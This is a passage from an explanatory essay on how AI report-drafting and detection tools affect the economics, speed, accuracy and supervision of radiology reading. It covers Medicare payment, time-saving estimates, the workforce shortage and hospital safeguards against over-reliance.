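The third proposal is to test residents regularly without AI. Li and colleagues suggest having them read the same kinds of cases with and without AI, while a supervisor records when they accept, change or reject the AI's suggestions. They also want researchers to check whether gains last six to twelve months. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, a 2026 review, found that few programs measure competence objectively or follow trainees over time.

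A year-long trial could randomly assign residents to see the AI's output immediately or only after submitting their own draft, with seniors correcting both groups the same amount. Every few months, both groups would read new cases without AI, including some with abnormalities that the software misses. Fu and colleagues calculated that they needed 26 residents per group to detect a moderate difference. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 100 per group, so many hospitals would have to take part.

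## Why hospitals have doctors supervise AI

Educators want residents to read each image before they see the AI's answer. This takes slightly longer than reading without AI, because the resident also has to look at the AI's answer afterward. A hospital that buys software to save radiologists' time therefore has a financial reason to let them start from the AI's answer and check it. Professional rules and legal risk also give it reasons to keep a doctor's name on the report. These pressures favor having radiologists check the AI's reads, whether or not that is the most accurate arrangement. How hospitals have responded to them is harder to document.

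### How Medicare pays for readings and for AI

Medicare pays a set fee for each type of examination, regardless of how long the radiologist takes to read it. It calculates the fee by multiplying the examination's relative value units, which reflect the work and expense involved, by a dollar amount called the conversion factor.

Those fees have been falling. Gregory Nicola, who chairs the American College of Radiology's Commission on Economics, writes that the conversion factor fell by 3.4 percent in 2024, largely because the law required Medicare to offset higher payments for office visits. Radiologists rarely bill for office visits, so they took the cut but got little of the increase. Radiology Business' *ACR says Medicare physician payments are unsustainable, urges congressional action* reports the College's figure that Medicare's payments to physicians have dropped 33 percent since 2000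 after inflation. The College lobbies for higher fees, but a practice that earns less per scan still has a clear incentive to protect its income by reading more scans or spending less on each.

Nicola writes that most AI applications are not reimbursed, so their financial value is limited to "cost avoidance rather than revenue enhancement." One of Medicare's regional contractors has proposed denying coverage for an AI tool that analyzes brain MRI, which would affect radiology providers in ten states, according to Radiology Business (2026).

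While Medicare paid separately for CAD, a clinic could earn money by adding the software to a full reading, even if it saved no time. Without such a payment, the clinic has to recover the software's cost in another way, most obviously by saving radiologists' time.

AI can bring in revenue as well as save time, because finding more disease gives a hospital more follow-up scans and treatment to bill for. Prashant Warier, the founder of the AI company Qure.ai, says in Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) that his company's selling point is "more about early diagnosis than reducing workload." A hospital that buys AI for this reason has less need to cut the time radiologists spend reading scans.

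### What half a minute is worth

At Northwestern, AI drafts saved radiologists 29.4 seconds per X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues valued a chest X-ray reading at $10, and their radiologists took 2.8 minutes over one, which puts a radiologist's time at about $3.60 a minute. The saving per X-ray is then

(29.4 ÷ 60) × $3.60 ≈ $1.76,

or about $176,000 per 100,000 X-rays. Northwestern's margin of error allows anything from about $47,000 to $305,000.

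The table compares this with two arrangements in which the radiologist still does a full reading. The ten seconds in the first row is an assumption. The six seconds in the second row is how much longer radiologists took in Agarwal's experiment when they could see the AI's predictions.

| Arrangement | Change in time per X-ray | Effect on costs per 100,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads alone, then looks at the AI's answer | 10 seconds more | $60,000 more |
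| Radiologist reads with the AI's predictions on screen | 6 seconds more | $36,000 more |
| Radiologist edits an AI draft | 29 seconds less | $176,000 less |

These figures don't include the software's price. If a drafting tool's only financial benefit is saved time, it has to cost less than $1.76 per X-ray, including installation and support, to save money. Medicare's old payment for CAD was about $7, four times that.

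The hospital also has to use the time it saves. Saving 29.4 seconds on each of 100,000 X-rays frees about 817 hours, or roughly two-fifths of a full-time job. If salaried radiologists read the same number of scans as before, the hospital saves no money. It has to give them more scans, employ fewer of them or buy less outside help. The consultancy VMG Health's *At the Breaking Point* describes one kind of outside help, outsourced night reading, as "incredibly expensive."

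A very small change in accuracy could outweigh the $176,000 time saving. If one missed finding costs $10,000 in later treatment and lost health, 18 extra misses among 100,000 X-rays would cancel the saving, while preventing 18 misses would roughly double the drafts' value. Northwestern's review of 800 reports was far too small to detect a change of that size.

Most of that gain or loss would not appear in the hospital's accounts. The patient suffers the harm, and an insurer pays for much of the later treatment. The hospital may earn money from that treatment, although it risks a lawsuit. A hospital that considers only its own budget will therefore give the half minute too much weight relative to accuracy. It will be too willing to accept a fast tool that causes misses and too reluctant to pay for a slow one that prevents them.

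### Saving time without looking less

Radiologists may be able to save time without examining images less carefully, because much of their work is writing. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Jeff Chang, a co-founder of the software company Rad AI, says reporting takes up 75 to 80 percent of a radiologist's day. One Rad AI product writes the report's impression from findings the radiologist has already dictated. According to the article, this saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. At $3.60 a minute, that hour would be worth $216.

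The order of work matters more here than how much AI is used. With this product, the radiologist searches the image and states her findings before the software writes anything. She still has to check the impression, but she can compare it with her own findings, and it can't have influenced where she looked. A hospital that wants both speed and independent reading could start with tools like this.

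Screening programs with two readers can also drop the second. Sweden's MASAI trial did this for most mammograms, which cut the number of readings by 44 percent. The trial still instructed radiologists to read the mammograms before turning on the AI's marks. American hospitals usually have only one reader, so they don't have this option.

Larger savings are harder to explain by faster writing alone. In late 2025, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a division of the large American practice Radiology Partners, announced that its tool for drafting X-ray and head CT reports had cut reading time by up to 76 percent. If Chang's estimate is right, the tool would have to eliminate nearly all of the writing to save that much time without radiologists also spending less time examining the image. The figure is a maximum from the company's own early tests, and the tool was still an investigational device.

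Mosaic also announced that 87 to 98 percent of the AI's results needed "one or fewer clinically significant edits." This measure counts a draft with one serious error as a success. The radiologist still has to find that error, and may spend a quarter of the usual time on the reading.

### Tools that add work

Some AI tools slow radiologists down. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist and practice president in Grand Rapids, Michigan, considers himself an AI optimist, but he told Issue Number One that AI "adds complexity, it adds work" and requires him to make more decisions every day. He named false alarms and invented findings as major problems. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70 percent of radiologists had a positive view of AI tools, but only 46 percent said the tools were as accurate as they had expected.

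Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says in Imaging Technology News that detection and triage software can slow radiologists because they have to track down every mark and decide whether it is real, whereas a drafted report saves time and effort. If he is right, a hospital disappointed by detection and triage software has a reason to buy software that drafts reports. Its radiologists would then start from the software's draft rather than use software to supplement their own reading.

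The effect also varies between hospitals. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (2026) examined 185,044 CT reports by 74 radiologists at two Beijing hospitals, before and after each hospital introduced software that detects lung nodules. The software analyzed only chest scans, so the researchers used other CT scans for comparison. They timed junior radiologists from opening the images to submitting a draft for a senior radiologist to review.

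At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, the average time for a chest scan fell from 9.2 minutes to 8.5 in the first year with AI and about 6.6 in the second. The time for other scans hardly changed. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, chest scans took 0.9 minutes longer in the first year, relative to other scans, but this could be due to chance.

The study's overall result, an increase of 0.86 minutes, is probably misleading. Before AI, 79 percent of the chest scans came from Changgung, where they took about six minutes. Afterward, 75 percent came from Anzhen, where they took longer. That shift would raise the average even if AI changed nothing. The researchers adjusted for general differences between the hospitals, but apparently not for chest scans being slower than other scans at Anzhen and faster at Changgung. The separate results are a better guide and suggest that a hospital may wait more than a year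 for most of the benefit, if it comes at all.

The study did not measure accuracy. The junior radiologists at Anzhen may have become faster because they learned to use the software well, or because they stopped searching for nodules themselves.

### Why a doctor still signs

A hospital could save much more if no doctor looked at most images. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, proposed this for breast screening in March 2026, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. Radiologists would check only the images that the AI had flagged as abnormal. Katz expected "major savings" and said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. He asked other hospital executives why they should not push New York State to let AI read images "without a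 radiologist."

Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital system with tight finances, called the idea a potential "game-changer." David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center network, said the AI his hospitals use is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 when it clears a woman who is not at high risk. That is close to the Johns Hopkins result, in which radiologists found cancer in about 5 of every 10,000 women the AI had rated low risk. Both figures may be too low, since a cancer that everyone missed can take years to appear.

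Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death." Jack Brunner, radiology director for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*.

Suhail's prediction overstates the evidence on screening mammograms. In the Spanish trial where radiologists did not read low-risk mammograms, screening with AI found more cancers than reading by two radiologists, though it also recalled more women. But Katz's broader claim is also too strong, because a chest X-ray can show many diseases, and the AI in Agarwal's experiment was worse than most radiologists at detecting some of them.

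The American College of Radiology's standards still call for a physician's report on every examination. Katz has called for new state rules, which suggests that New York's current ones restrict what he wants to do. Even companies that sell AI drafts promise that a doctor will supervise. In Mosaic Clinical Technologies' announcement, Nina Kottler stressed that radiologists "maintain full oversight and accountability."

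Having doctors supervise AI also affects who is blamed for errors. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion article, argues that replacing radiologists would shift the risk to patients. Supervision puts some of the risk on the radiologist, who signs for a reading she may have had little time to check. Mock jurors were more lenient when a radiologist had first read the scan without AI, but that extra reading adds time.

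A hospital in this position needs a radiologist, but it earns nothing extra if she reads independently alongside the AI. Having her check the AI's work meets the physician requirement in the least time. This explanation fits the prices and the rules, but it is an inference about motives. A hospital might also choose AI drafts because its radiologists like them or because it believes they improve reports.

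### Practices built around AI drafts

Some companies now run radiology practices themselves rather than only selling software. *How AI is reshaping radiology* (Here & Now, September 30, 2026), a public radio report, describes new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better.

Epsilon Health, one such company, uses AI in the daily work of board-certified radiologists and handles more than 2,500 imaging studies a day, according to AuntMinnie's *Epsilon Health raises $27.6M for AI-native radiology practice*. It has served more than 250,000 patients and expects to review 1 percent of the country's daily X-rays in 2026.

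Tripp Jones of Uncork Capital writes in *Investing in Epsilon Health* that the company's radiologists interpret scans "2-3x faster than before." He gives the average radiologist's workload as 50 studies a day. At that rate, 2,500 studies a day would take 50 radiologists, but at two to three times the speed they would take only 17 to 25. A software company can charge hospitals for part of that saving. A company that runs the practice can keep all of it, so it has a stronger reason to shorten each reading. Jones has a financial interest in Epsilon because Uncork invested in it, and he gives no error rates.

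He also writes that the AI improves because each correction by a radiologist becomes new training data. This works well for errors that radiologists notice. But if a radiologist also misses a tumor that the draft omitted, the AI could learn from the signed report as a correct example of a normal scan. Epsilon could reduce this problem by having other radiologists read a sample of scans without seeing the draft.

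Natoe AI, which reads scans remotely for hospitals and imaging centers, advertises verification reading. Its chief executive, Rakesh Deshmukh, says in a press release that a draft with the key findings is ready before radiologists "open the case" (Natoe AI, 2026). The company describes its AI as FDA-cleared. Mesko found no authorized device that uses generative AI, so the clearance presumably covers software that detects particular findings, not a model that writes whole reports from images.

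Established organizations are investing too. Radiology Partners, whose network has more than 4,000 radiologists and handles over 55 million studies a year, has already given thousands of them its Mosaic Reporting software, according to Imaging Technology News' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Introduces AI-Native Reporting Platform Built for Radiology Workflows* (2026). Mosaic's image-drafting tool is a separate product, so not all of these radiologists necessarily check AI readings of images. Four US health systems with more than 100 hospitals between them invested $8 million in Rad AI, 24x7 reports. They can now profit from sales of the software as well as from the time it saves.

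### When the alternative is a late reading

The case for verification is strongest where there are too few radiologists. The number practicing in the United States rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, but the population grew almost as fast, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population is also aging, and older people need more scans. Meanwhile, the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022, an article from the ACR reports.

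If radiologists keep leaving at the higher rate that followed the pandemic and the number of training positions stays the same, the workforce will be about 21 percent larger in 2055. Demand will grow by between 17 percent for MRI and 25 percent for CT, so the shortage would stay about the same.

A patient who waits days for a reading may be worse off than one whose radiologist quickly checks an AI draft. Using a draft may not lower the report's quality, since reports written from drafts had fewer important discrepancies in Aidoc's large comparison. Some hospitals cannot offer an unhurried independent reading, so it is unfair to them to compare verification with one.

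But the shortage does not justify every increase in speed. According to a federal projection cited by the ACR, the country will have 90 percent of the radiologists it needs in 2038. To close that gap, each radiologist would have to read about 11 percent more scans and spend about 10 percent less time on each. Northwestern's drafts cut documentation time for X-rays by 15.5 percent. If other scans allowed similar savings, software could close the average gap without the doubling or tripling that Jones describes. Rural hospitals and night shifts would probably need more help than average.

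Hospitals can also increase capacity without AI. The ACR describes a large practice that gained 10 percent more capacity, without hiring anyone, by letting its radiologists choose how much they worked and concentrate on their specialties. Other practices use help desks to protect radiologists from interruptions. The ACR, a professional body, chose these examples, and they may not work everywhere, but a 10 percent gain is about two-thirds of what Northwestern got from AI drafts.

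### Whether hospitals demand faster reading after buying AI

If the argument about incentives is right, hospitals will expect more scans per shift once they have paid for AI. Issue Number One reports that AI is raising expectations for radiologists to review more images in less time, but it gives no figures and names no hospital that has raised its targets. Tobias Gilk, a radiology consultant, told the publication that some radiologists' jobs will become easier and others may become harder, and that nobody can yet predict which.

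There is better evidence that radiologists work faster with some tools. Reporting times fell in ordinary practice at Northwestern and Beijing Anzhen, but neither study tracked how the saved time was used. The hospitals could have cleared a backlog, sent people home earlier or allowed longer for difficult scans, none of which would require a higher quota.

Radiologists can also read faster without pressure from management. A radiologist paid by the number of scans she reads has her own reason to accept a draft quickly, and one who is behind at the end of a shift may also accept it quickly.

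Some hospitals add AI without removing any human reading. At Johns Hopkins, one radiologist read each mammogram both before and after the hospital bought its AI software. Nicola writes that AI has so far not significantly changed how efficiently radiologists interpret images or how soon they report them. If that is true of most hospitals, few can have raised their targets much because of AI, though many may hope to.

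Researchers could test the prediction by comparing hospitals that bought AI with similar ones that did not. They would need to know how many scans each radiologist was expected to read per shift and how long she spent on each scan, before and after the purchase. Hospital systems already record when a radiologist opens a scan and submits a report, which is how the Beijing researchers measured drafting time. The expected number of scans would be harder to obtain, because it may appear only in employment contracts and internal schedules.

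### What safeguards hospitals use

Radiology Partners uses language models to monitor how its radiologists respond to AI. The models turn the free text of signed reports into structured data, which the practice can compare with the AI's results. According to Radiology Business, the aim is to learn whether radiologists appropriately reject incorrect results and whether the AI improves detection of important findings. The practice has also announced a partnership with a Stanford laboratory to develop better ways to monitor AI.

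Comparing the AI's output with the signed report could reveal a radiologist who accepts nearly everything, which is the warning sign Kottler looks for. The comparison is less useful for finding omissions, because a tumor left out of both would not show up as a difference.

Training is another safeguard. Kottler told Knowable Magazine that radiologists need to know when a particular tool fails, not just how accurate it is overall. They might learn, for example, that it is wrong on 30 percent of scans in which the patient moved. But in a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, only 11 percent of physicians reported extensive training in AI, and more than a quarter reported none.

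Both safeguards address over-reliance, but neither measures whether a radiologist can still read well without AI. A hospital could therefore monitor acceptance rates for years without noticing a loss of skill. To detect that loss, it would have to test radiologists with the software off or hide the AI's output on some ordinary scans.

Hiding the AI's output on some X-rays would not cost much. A hospital that hid it on 2,000 of 100,000 X-rays, or 2 percent, would lose about $3,500 in time savings. Having a second radiologist read those 2,000 at $10 each would add $20,000. The total is about 13 percent of the $176,000 that the drafts save across all 100,000 X-rays, before subtracting the cost of the software.
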